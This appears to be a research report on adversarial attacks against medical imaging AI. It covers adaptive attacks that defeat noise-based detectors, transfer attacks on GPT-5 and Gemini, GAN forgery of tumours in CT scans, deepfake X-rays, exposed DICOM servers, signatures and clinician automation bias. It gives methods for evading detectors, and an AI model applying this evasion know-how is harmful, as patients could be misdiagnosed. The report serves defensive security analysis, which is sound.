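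The linear example shows why noise need not undo a perturbation. A change of 0.02 per pixel in the worst direction moved the patient's score from 1 to −1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the strength that worked best across the tested models, would typically move the score by only 0.03 in either direction. The wrong answer would not change, so the detector would not flag the image. Deep networks are less regular than linear models, which is why the detector catches standard attacks, but an attacker can search for perturbations that behave as they would in a linear model.

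Researchers have already done this to an older detector that used the same idea. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) compared a model's scores for each label before and after adding noise. Later the same year, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) described ways around it. One is to include the noise in the attack. For an altered image x′, noise η and a desired wrong answer t, the attacker minimises

L = α · ℓ(x′, t) + (1 − α) · average of ℓ(x′ + η, t),

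where ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from t, and α sets the balance between the two goals. The experiments used α = 0.25 and averaged over ten noisy copies. The resulting image gets the same wrong answer with and without noise. Tramèr and colleagues included this detector among the 13 defences they defeated, and in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) they trace its failure to a common misconception, that the quirks of standard attacks can reveal all attacks.

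Levy and colleagues found the same weakness in five defences designed for medical imaging. They rebuilt each defence, confirmed that it performed roughly as its developers had reported, and then tailored an attack to it, using perturbations no larger than in the original tests. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Defence and images | Clean images | Original attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
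| Detector of unusual activity inside the network, chest X-rays | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Several networks averaged, lung CT | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Built-in noise remover, chest X-rays | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Extra layers meant to resist small changes, chest X-rays | 84.6 | 50 | 22.9 |
| Adversarial training plus detector, chest X-rays | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training plus detector, retinal scans | 99 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

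Most of the methods were simple. To get past the first detector, the attacker replaced its complicated formula with the distance from a typical image's activity, and minimised that distance while fooling the diagnostic model. Computing a perturbation for each network and averaging them was enough to defeat the averaged networks. A transfer attack from substitutes that used the same defence defeated the noise remover, so the attacker didn't need its parameters.

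Levy and colleagues conclude that the five defences provide no security. That is fair for the first three, but models using the other two still classified between 14% and 23% of the images correctly. To test the averaged networks and the extra layers, they had to use a different network design because the original performed poorly on their data, so those results may not apply exactly to the published versions.

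The 2026 noise detector is not one of the five, so their failure doesn't prove that it would fail too. The failure of *The Odds are Odd* is stronger evidence because the idea is nearly identical. A direct test would give the attacker the model, the noise level and the alarm threshold θ, fixed at 3% false positives. The attacker would minimise L, continue well past the decision boundary, and stay within the original limit on pixel changes. Researchers would then count the share of images that receive the wrong diagnosis and move by less than θ when the detector adds noise. If that share stayed low under several different attacks of this kind, the results would support the claim of resistance. If it rose close to the success rate against an undefended model, the detector would be useful only against attackers who don't know about it.

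The test should also include a weaker attacker, since few outsiders would have the model's parameters. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether someone who doesn't know how a detector of this type works could get past it just by sending queries. In a hospital, an attacker may not even be able to send queries.

Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals secure their networks and use digital signatures, which reveal any change to a scan, instead of relying on such detectors.

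### Tests on products that hospitals can buy

No published study appears to have tested an adversarial attack on an imaging product that a company sells or a regulator has authorised. The models in this section are research networks, mostly trained on public images. These include seven of the best chest X-ray models from a scientific competition, which *CoRPA* tested.

In the closest thing to a commercial test, *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked two general-purpose AI models that can describe medical images, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since overtaken by newer models. They also attacked four smaller models, two of them specialised in medicine. For each scan, a language model wrote a plausible wrong diagnosis. The attack then altered patches of background, away from the diseased area, so that four public image models represented the scan as similar to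 a picture of that text. It also drew the models' attention away from the disease. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels.

Another language model graded the results from 0 to 1, giving more credit for subtle changes to the diagnosis. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL, an open model, and between 0.46 and 0.48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro in most comparisons. The Gemini score fell to 0.33 when changes to the image were limited to four grey levels. The grades don't measure how many patients would be misdiagnosed, and part of each may reflect mistakes the models would have made anyway. Still, they suggest that the attack can transfer to a closed commercial model when its image-reading component resembles public ones.

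An authorised imaging product could be easier or harder to attack than the research models. If a company fine-tuned a public network on public chest X-rays, an attacker could build a close copy, and the results for matching pretrained models would be the better guide. A product with its own design and a large private training archive would be closer to the cases in Bortsova and colleagues' tables where the attack had little effect. Most products also process an image before passing it to the model, for example by resizing it or adjusting its contrast, which may weaken a perturbation that the attacker computed without these steps. Buyers usually can't tell which case applies, because companies rarely publish these details.

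Developers could measure this themselves. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the company or an outside organisation test a closed system against the most likely attackers, using substitute models that differ from it in realistic ways, and keep the details of the attacks confidential. A white-box test would also cover the worst case, in which someone has extracted the model. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) argues that regulators should require robustness tests before approving medical AI. Its experiments mainly simulated white-box attacks, so they give little evidence of how often an outsider would succeed against a product in use.

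## Altered scans that also mislead radiologists

Most of the attacks in the last two sections barely change what a scan shows, so a radiologist can still reach the right diagnosis from the altered image. An attacker can also change the anatomy in the image by adding or removing a tumour, which gives both the radiologist and the diagnostic model false evidence.

Adversarial training doesn't solve this problem, because a model that detects a convincing fake tumour has classified the image correctly. The image no longer matches the patient, and it may contain no sign of the alteration.

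### How CT-GAN adds and removes lung nodules

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues built software that adds nodules to CT scans of the lungs or removes them. A nodule is a small round mass of tissue. Most nodules under 8 mm across are harmless, but larger ones may be cancer. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that form a 3D image, which can have more than 157 million voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels.

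The software uses generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator, G, produces images, and the discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is real. In the standard form, training seeks

min over G, max over D: average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image)).

The discriminator raises this quantity by distinguishing real images from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real.

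In CT-GAN, the generator receives a small cube of lung tissue with its centre blanked out and uses the surrounding tissue to fill the gap with content that joins up with nearby structures. Mirsky and colleagues trained one GAN on nodules 10 to 16 mm across, so that it adds a large nodule, and another on harmless spots under 3 mm, so that it produces tissue that looks healthy. The software then blends the cube back into the scan. Each cube makes up only about 0.02% of a large scan.

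The researchers also tried a cruder method, using software to paste real nodules into ten healthy scans. This did not fool a radiologist who knew about the tampering and recognised all ten, but who also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their texture didn't match their surroundings.

### The test inside a hospital

With a hospital's permission, the researchers also tested whether an outsider could intercept its scans. One night they entered the radiology department when cleaning staff opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network. They then scanned a medical dummy and captured the images, which the hospital's systems sent without effective encryption.

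The test shows that someone inside the building could have accessed the scans before a radiologist saw them. It was separate from the experiment with radiologists, who read scans from a public research collection. Mirsky and colleagues do not report altering a real patient's scan. The hospital's weak encryption was not unusual. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

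### How radiologists and a screening model did

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans. For the first 80, they did not know that anyone had tampered with the images. Of these, 30 had cancer added, 30 had cancer removed and 20 were genuine. The researchers then explained the attack and gave them another 20 scans, five each with added cancer, removed cancer, real cancer and no cancer. A screening model that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017 also read the scans.

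| Altered scans misdiagnosed | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, unaware of the attack | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% | 87% |
| Screening model | 100% | 100% |

These are the paper's headline figures, but its detailed counts for the first 80 scans are slightly lower for removal. The radiologists missed the removed cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%), and the model missed it in 26 of 30 scans (87%). The paper also gives averages of 99.2% and 95.8% for the unaware readers, which appear to include the model as a fourth reader.

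The radiologists gave the right diagnosis in 59 of 60 readings of genuine scans, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors on the altered ones. They agreed that all the patients whose scans had cancer added needed follow-up, and that a third of them needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Before the warning, only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise where the software had removed a nodule.

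The figures after the warning are much less certain because they come from three radiologists reading five scans of each kind. A rate of 60% is nine readings out of 15, so even if the readings were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. There is stronger evidence that removals are hard to spot. When the radiologists judged individual places in the lungs, they recognised only 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected 5 of 23 untouched places.

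Mirsky and colleagues argue that including more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely with each other. That is reasonable for radiologists who don't suspect tampering, but less so for those warned about it, because one of the three learned to recognise a pattern that exposed several of the added nodules, and others might learn to do the same.

### Generated cancers in mammograms

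Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used GANs to insert cancer into mammograms (breast X-rays) or remove it from them. They tested the altered images on their own diagnostic model and on five breast imaging specialists.

The altered images fooled the model in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly, or 69.1%. Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%) and inserting it worked in 209 of 319 (65.5%). Despite the lower success rate for insertion, the model flagged inserted cancers at least as often as real ones, of which it recognised only 59.5%.

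The radiologists judged whether each image was real or fake and did not make diagnoses. They first judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, each pair with a third image showing the difference, and judged 440 new images.

| Reader, years of experience | Fakes recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
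|---|---|---|
| 1, 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2, 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3, 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4, 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5, under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |
| Average | 46% → 49% | 83% → 78% |

After the training, the five readers were on average three percentage points better at recognising fakes and about five points worse at recognising real images. Zhou and colleagues see promise in the training because two readers recognised many more fakes, but one of those two also became much more suspicious of real images, and the least experienced reader got worse at finding fakes. Nobody explained the examples to the readers, so better teaching might achieve more.

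Radiologists can also doubt real scans. Before seeing any fakes, the five judged 100 mammograms without being told that all were real. Three of them each failed to recognise at least 40 as real.

### Fakes from general-purpose image generators

Mickael Tordjman (2026) and his team tested whether radiologists could tell real X-rays from ones generated by ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Seventeen radiologists from six countries first assessed 154 images, half of them generated, without knowing the purpose of the study. Seven noticed that some images came from AI. Once all 17 knew this, they told real from generated images with an average accuracy of 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a model built to generate chest X-rays, accuracy was 70%.

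According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the fakes often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, overly straight spines and unusually clean fractures. Radiologists with more years of experience were no better at spotting the fakes, but specialists in bones and joints did better than their colleagues.

A generator makes fewer such mistakes if it starts from a real image. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted two newer general-purpose models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, with descriptions of disease from real radiology reports. In half the cases they also supplied a normal chest X-ray from a person of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists then judged 1,280 generated and 320 real X-rays,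 one at a time.

The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the images generated from text alone as fake, but only 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray, and 30.2% when gpt-image-2 made them from a real X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real images fake. Fake images of collapsed lungs were the easiest to recognise, perhaps because the models struggle to draw the fine line at the edge of the lung.

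The largest group of readers was 182 radiologists, who judged 20 generated and 10 real images of several kinds. Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh made the fakes with a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to medical images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that the radiologists recognised 75% of the fakes and 83.4% of the real images. They recognised 91% of X-rays but 70% of CT images, and 24% recognised the most convincing fake, a CT image of the head. With so few images, one or two good fakes can change the result for a whole type of scan.

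The table puts the studies on a common scale by giving real and fake images equal weight, so that guessing would score 50%.

| Study | Readers | Fakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, before training | 5 | Real mammograms, altered | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | X-rays generated from a real X-ray | 63% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | X-rays generated from text | 74% |
| Tordjman, GPT-4o images | 17 | X-rays generated by ChatGPT | 75% |
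| Cronshaw and Williams | 182 | Several kinds, fully generated | 79% |

The studies used different images and readers, so small differences between their scores mean little. But the two lowest scores are for fakes that began as real scans, and Wang and colleagues found the same effect when the same four radiologists judged both kinds of fake. An attacker trying to change a particular patient's diagnosis would have reason to start from that patient's scan.

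### How much skill a forger needs now

To build CT-GAN, Mirsky and colleagues needed 888 lung scans with radiologists' annotations, and each GAN took 26 hours to train on a graphics card. Wang and colleagues only had to describe the disease in words and, for the more convincing fakes, supply a normal X-ray. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) used ten image editors, including general-purpose ones from Google and OpenAI, to produce 60,000 altered images by adding or removing signs of disease in chest X-rays, brain MRI images and photographs of the retina. However, a language model rather than a radiologist judged whether the edits used to refine the instructions were convincing.

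The change is clearest for single flat images. A forged CT scan has to be consistent across hundreds of cross-sections, and the studies of general-purpose generators did not test that. Specialised software can already produce such scans, and Mirsky and colleagues published the code for theirs in 2019.

Wang and colleagues worked with cropped, square images in ordinary picture formats. To put a convincing fake into a hospital's records, an attacker inside the hospital would need a full-resolution DICOM file and network access. A patient who sends an image to an insurer may need neither. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) identifies patient uploads, outside referrals and messages as the ways unverified images reach clinicians and insurers. Wang and colleagues warn that people could turn their own normal X-rays into evidence of illness, but did not study actual fraud.

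### Software that looks for generated scans

Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, trained a detector on real images and images from 12 medical image generators. Its average accuracy was 91.6%, while seven older methods trained on the same images scored between 60.5% and 71.8%. On a sample of ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray images, the detector scored 89.8%, compared with 72.3% for a radiologist. Its accuracy was 86.6% on retinal images from a generator that was not represented in its training data.

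These fakes were fully generated and only 256 pixels wide, so the results are weak evidence about small changes to genuine scans. *GAN-based Medical Image Small Region Forgery Detection via a Two-Stage Cascade Framework* (2022) presents a detector for such changes, trained on CT-GAN's alterations. It checks each cross-section and can raise an alarm when several neighbouring ones look suspicious. In a test on eight complete scans, it found traces of tampering but also marked folds in clothing and calcified muscle. *M3Dsynth* (2023) provides a larger test set of more than 8,000 CT scans altered with three generators.

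Language models vary widely in how well they detect generated X-rays. In Tordjman's study, accuracy on X-rays made by GPT-4o was 85% for GPT-4o itself, 83% for GPT-5, 59% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hospital can't assume that a forger used a generator whose images its detector can reliably identify.

A forger with a copy of a hospital's detector could also train a GAN to fool it, because a GAN's generator already learns by trying to fool a detector, the discriminator. Li and colleagues did not test such an attack. Mirsky and colleagues consider a digital signature from the scanner the best way to detect tampering, because it doesn't depend on how realistic the forgery looks.

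### What the reading tests leave out

Fakes made up half or more of the images in most of these tests, and readers usually knew to look for them. Fakes would be rare in a hospital. If 10 of 10,000 X-rays were fakes made from real images, then at the rates Wang and colleagues measured, radiologists would recognise three or four of them and wrongly suspect about 760 genuine X-rays. With so many false alarms, radiologists would soon stop reporting their suspicions.

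Image quality also affects how well radiologists spot fake images. Zhou and colleagues reduced their mammograms to roughly half their original width, which may have hidden flaws. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists did no better than chance on chest X-rays 128 pixels wide but reached 71% accuracy at 512 pixels.

Clinicians also have information that the test readers lacked. A biopsy of an added tumour would find no cancer, although the patient would already have faced the fear and risk of the procedure. A tumour removed from a scan is more dangerous in this respect, because doctors have no reason to order another test after a normal scan unless the patient has symptoms.

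Earlier scans could expose either change. A large tumour visible last month should not have vanished without treatment, and a replacement image of another body would not match the patient's anatomy. When Wang and colleagues showed radiologists the fakes they had missed beside a real X-ray of the same disease, the radiologists picked out the fake about 80% of the time. But the real X-ray came from a different patient, so the test doesn't show how well a patient's own earlier scan would work. An attacker who controls the archive could also alter the earlier scans, and Mirsky and colleagues found that their method could make a false nodule appear to grow from one scan to the next. Copies held by the patient or another hospital would still show the original anatomy.

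## How an altered image could reach a diagnosis

A hospital scan passes through several computers, and at least one person assesses it, before it affects treatment. For an attack to succeed, the attacker has to change the image somewhere along the way, and everyone who could still catch the error has to miss it.

### Where someone could change the image

The scanner sends each scan to the PACS, and the radiologist and the AI tool work from separate copies. The radiologist then writes a report, and the treating doctor acts on it, usually together with symptoms, blood tests and earlier scans.

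Levy and colleagues point out that which scans an attacker can alter depends on the attacker's position. Someone on the connection to one scanner can alter that machine's images, someone inside the archive can alter every stored scan, and someone at a workstation can alter the scans that one radiologist opens. An attacker could get in through the internet, the hospital's Wi-Fi or physical access. The CT-GAN team gained physical access in one night.

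| Where the change happens | Who could make it | Who gets the altered image | Would the scanner's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera or scanner | Patient, operator | AI tool and reader | No |
| Inside the scanner, before signing | Supplier, service technician, intruder | AI tool and reader | No |
| On the way to the archive, or in it | Intruder, IT staff | AI tool and reader | Yes |
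| On the way to the AI tool | Intruder, supplier of the router or cloud service | AI tool only | Yes, if the tool checks |
| In the AI tool's result | Intruder, AI supplier | Nobody; the image is intact | No |
| Before a patient or outside clinic submits the image | Patient, clinic | AI tool and reader | Only if the recipient demands the original signature |

Insiders don't need to break into a hospital's systems. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the people whose normal work gives them access to clinical data. The paper is about corrupting training data, but some of the same people also handle current patients' scans. The paper also describes a hypothetical scenario in which tampering at one supplier of a widely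 used medical model could affect an estimated 50 to 200 institutions at once.

### How many imaging servers are open to the internet

Thousands of medical imaging servers accept connections from anyone on the internet, although image archives should sit behind a firewall. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026 and found 6,646 addresses that appeared to offer DICOM services. They discarded 2,625 as probable decoys, which researchers set up to watch attackers, or as other false responses. That left 4,021, of which 3,979 accepted a connection without a login or encryption and answered a test message. Of those, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

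For ethical reasons, the researchers sent nothing beyond the test message, so they presume but did not confirm that a stranger could also read, add or replace images on these servers. Many of the servers may not hold current patients' scans. Only 256 were identifiable as PACS products, and most ran open-source components that manufacturers also build into printers and other devices. But the scan covered just five network ports and no web portals, so it will have missed some exposed systems.

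*A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by Huq and Alves for the security company TrendAI, reports a similar total of 3,627 exposed servers in November and December 2025, a third of them in the United States. The two counts would be further apart if they used the same rule for servers that do not identify their software. The TrendAI count includes about 1,175 of these servers, but Yaben and colleagues treat them as probable decoys, because every genuine DICOM viewer they tested identified its software. Applying their rule to the TrendAI count would cut it to about 2,450. If the rule is wrong, their own count should rise by up to 1,194, to nearly 5,200.

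Encryption is rare on these servers. Only five of those that Huq and Alves found (0.14%) used the port reserved for DICOM's standard encryption, although a few others may encrypt traffic on other ports. Nearly all (99.56%) accepted callers who gave a generic default name instead of the server's own. These percentages describe servers already left open, so they are a poor guide to how many hospitals encrypt traffic on their internal networks.

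The problem is also slow to go away. About half of the exposed services had disappeared by April, probably because they were temporary or had changed address. Yaben and colleagues then warned the operators of the rest, but fewer than 5% of the changes the team observed by May made a service meaningfully safer. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports a small number of systems in Britain, just over 30, that answered DICOM requests on the most common port.

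The number of interested attackers is harder to estimate. Yaben and colleagues ran a decoy server for 324 days, and most visitors who sent it a test message did nothing more. The researchers suspect that skilled attackers recognised the decoy and left. It seems at least as likely that most visitors were surveying the internet and had no interest in medical images.

Even with a completely open archive, an attacker who wanted to harm a particular patient would still have to find the right scan and replace it before anyone read it. To fool only the AI tool, they would also need the model or a good substitute.

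### What a digital signature proves

Encryption protects a scan while it travels. A digital signature stays with the file, so it can reveal a change made at any later point. The scanner first computes a hash, H(x), which is a short code derived from the image data x. It then combines the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds:

s = Sign(private key, H(x)).

The workstation or AI tool receives a file x′ with the signature s. It computes H(x′) and uses the scanner's public key to check that s matches. If even one signed pixel has changed by one grey level, the hash is different and the check fails. An adaptive attacker who knows how the check works would still need the private key to sign an altered image.

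A valid signature proves only that the signed data have not changed since someone with the key signed them, so a misleading image can still be properly signed. This can happen if a dermatologist sticks a patterned patch on the lens, a patient sends a friend to be scanned under the patient's name, or an intruder's software alters the image inside the scanner before the signing step. If the signature covers only the pixels, someone can also attach them to a different patient's details without invalidating it.

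An attacker could avoid a signature check by deleting a scan, or by removing its signature if the hospital accepts unsigned files. A hospital could reject all unsigned files only if every scanner and outside clinic it deals with could sign theirs. Routine processing, such as compressing or resizing an image, also changes the image's hash, so the signature no longer matches. The AI tool therefore has to check the original before preparing it for the model, or the system that processes the image has to sign the new version.

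The DICOM standard has a field for signatures, but Levy and colleagues report only that some scanners can create them. No one seems to have published a count of the hospitals that use signatures, so how much protection they give in practice is unknown.

### How often clinicians follow a wrong suggestion

Most diagnostic AI assists a clinician, who sees the result and makes the decision. If an attacker has changed only the AI tool's copy of the image, or has added a perturbation too faint to see, the disease is still visible to the clinician. What happens to the patient then depends on how much the clinician relies on the software. Researchers call excessive reliance automation bias, and several teams have measured it by showing radiologists wrong advice. None of these experiments involved an attack, but a radiologist usually can't tell why the advice is wrong.

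AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on a standard scale of suspicion. When readers saw the AI's rating first, they followed a wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they judged the mammogram first, they still changed a correct answer to match the wrong rating in 33.9% of cases.

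In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine doctors checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. They used a commercial product that had wrongly marked healthy vessels in half of the scans.

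| Experiment and measure | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane's team: followed wrong AI rating | 41.7% | about 37% | 30.0% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: wrong rating when the AI was right | 20.3% | 18.7% | 17.7% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: wrong rating when the AI was wrong | 80.2% | 75.2% | 54.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: sure that a healthy vessel was healthy, without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
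| Kim and colleagues: the same vessels, after a false AI alarm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in all three experiments, but only the most experienced aneurysm readers were unaffected. Each group had two readers in the Milan study and three in the aneurysm study, so the differences between groups are rough estimates.

The figures from Dratsch and colleagues are the most alarming and probably the least transferable. The researchers counted readers as wrong if they chose a neighbouring category, which would not always change the patient's care. They also compared results on different mammograms, so some of the gap could reflect harder images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the suggestions came from a simulated system rather than a product in use.

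Two other experiments had radiologists read the same images with and without AI, which shows how many errors the advice added. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) used 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, and invented the AI results. Some of these results wrongly called a cancer patient's X-ray normal. Radiologists failed to send 2.7% of those patients for a follow-up scan when they read the X-rays without AI, and 33.0% when they saw the false result. The figure was 26.7% if they believed nobody would keep the AI's result on file, and 20.7% if the software drew boxes around the areas it marked as suspicious on other X-rays. But each of these figures comes from five radiologists and just four X-rays.

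*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real AI product with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. For cancers the software missed on its own, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed they also inspected those images slightly less closely when using the AI.

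False alarms had the opposite effect in that study. On healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged, the readers were right more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers therefore advise companies to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But Bernstein and colleagues found that false alarms misled radiologists, and false alarms also misled the less experienced readers in the aneurysm study. Two of those readers said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

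Evidence from real screening suggests that radiologists can be sceptical when only an AI flags a patient. DOTmed reports that in a Swedish trial of about 55,000 women, doctors recalled 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that when the first opinion was wrong, a second reader's odds of making the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. An attacker would therefore probably find it easier to hide a disease from an AI-assisted radiologist than to fake one.

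The experiments could understate or overstate how often AI mistakes mislead readers in daily practice. The AI in these experiments made far more mistakes than a good product would, and readers who rarely see a mistake may trust the software more. Readers in an experiment also know that no patient depends on their answer, which could make them less careful.

Pesapane's team found that readers followed 36.1% of the AI's wrong ratings without heatmaps, which show the areas that most influenced the AI, and 17.8% with them. The heatmaps always came in the last round, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Heatmaps might also help less against an attacker, who can try to change the highlighted area along with the diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues' attack on general-purpose models already drew the models' attention away from the disease.

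### Systems that decide without a reader

An autonomous system's result determines the next step without anyone reading the image. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. A general clinic uses its result to decide whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, without a specialist having to look at the photographs first. The specialist would normally catch a false alarm when examining the eye, but a patient with a false all-clear might go undiagnosed until the next screening, or until their sight got worse.

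Other systems decide only how much human attention an image receives. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. An attacker who lowered the score of a mammogram showing cancer from 10 to 9 would remove the second reader, but one radiologist would still read the image.

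Doctors in the trial detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI, compared with 5.1 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by almost half. A screening programme that gave up the software for fear of attacks would lose these measured benefits, although nobody has yet seen such an attack in practice. Conti and colleagues note, however, that there are still no specific guidelines for using AI as an independent reader of mammograms.

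### From a wrong output to a missed patient

A simple calculation shows how much the reader matters. Suppose an attacker alters N scans of patients who have a disease, the model wrongly clears a share e of them, and the reader follows the wrong result in a share r of those cases. The number of patients missed because of the attack is

N × e × r.

A model that errs on 80% of 1,000 altered scans gives 800 wrong results. The last column of the table shows a weaker attack, such as one developed on a poorly matched substitute model.

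| Reader follows the wrong result in | Missed if the model errs on 80% | Missed if the model errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 80 | 20 |
| 30% of cases | 240 | 60 |
| 100% of cases (no independent reader) | 800 | 200 |

The middle row is closest to the experiments and leaves out patients whom the reader would have missed anyway. At the rates that Taib and colleagues measured, readers would miss 488 of the 800 patients (61%) when shown the wrong AI result and 232 (29%) without any AI. The attack would be responsible for the difference of 256 patients.

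The table applies only when the reader's image still shows the disease. If the attacker has removed a tumour from the scan, an independent reader is little help. The radiologists in the CT-GAN study missed about nine in ten such cases before they knew about the tampering. By starting with 1,000 altered scans, the calculation also assumes that the attacker has already got into the system and stayed unnoticed.

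### What cyberattacks on hospitals have done to patients

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a patient harmed by an adversarial image, but such a case would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Conti and colleagues cite an estimate that practising radiologists make errors in 3% to 6% of readings. At that rate, a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year would make 3,000 to 6,000 errors, and 50 more caused by an attacker would not stand out. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has ever been harmed. It is better evidence against frequent, large-scale attacks, because a discovered break-in, a confession or a ransom demand would probably have exposed some of them.

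Ordinary ransomware has harmed patients without anyone altering an image. On 3 June 2024 the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Many doctors could no longer order blood tests. The Independent's *Patient death at London hospital linked to cyber attack on NHS* reports more than 1,000 delayed cancer treatments, more than 1,000 postponed operations and 2,000 cancelled outpatient appointments. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports more than 10,000 cancelled appointments. The two counts may cover different things or date from different times.

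A year later, King's College Hospital's NHS trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. The attack was therefore part of the cause, but the trust did not say that the patient would otherwise have lived. The BBC also cites a Health Service Journal count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with severe harm in one case, moderate harm in 14 and low harm in the rest. It is unclear whether this count includes the death.

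Qilin also stole and published patients' data. According to Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (2026), Synnovis took nearly 18 months to complete its forensic investigation and begin telling NHS organisations whose data the group had taken. Bedfordshire Hospitals then reported that the stolen files included data on just under 30,000 of its patients. Two years after the attack, Mid and South Essex was still working out which patients about 2,380 affected records belonged to.

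Synnovis was one of many cases. Yaben and colleagues cite 309 cybersecurity incidents in European health care in 2023. They also describe how the 2024 ransomware attacks on the US hospital operator Ascension and the US payment processor Change Healthcare forced hospitals to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and keep records by hand.

Criminals who have broken into a hospital network have good reason to prefer ransomware, which works without a diagnostic model to fool or a particular patient to target and puts immediate pressure on the hospital to pay. Levy and colleagues describe a possible attack that also relies on extortion, in which criminals tamper with an unknown number of scans and demand money to undo the damage. The criminals would not have to fool an AI tool. They might not even have to alter many images, because a hospital without signatures or clean backup copies could not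 quickly tell which scans it could still trust.

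## What medical device rules require

A hospital can secure its own network, but it usually has to use an AI tool as the manufacturer built it. Regulators decide what the manufacturer must show about security before selling the tool and what it must fix afterwards. In the United States, the binding rules cover cybersecurity in general and don't mention inputs designed to mislead a model. The European Union's AI Act does, but that part won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Neither the US nor the EU rules specify a minimum share of attacked images that a model must classify correctly.

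### Binding duties in the United States

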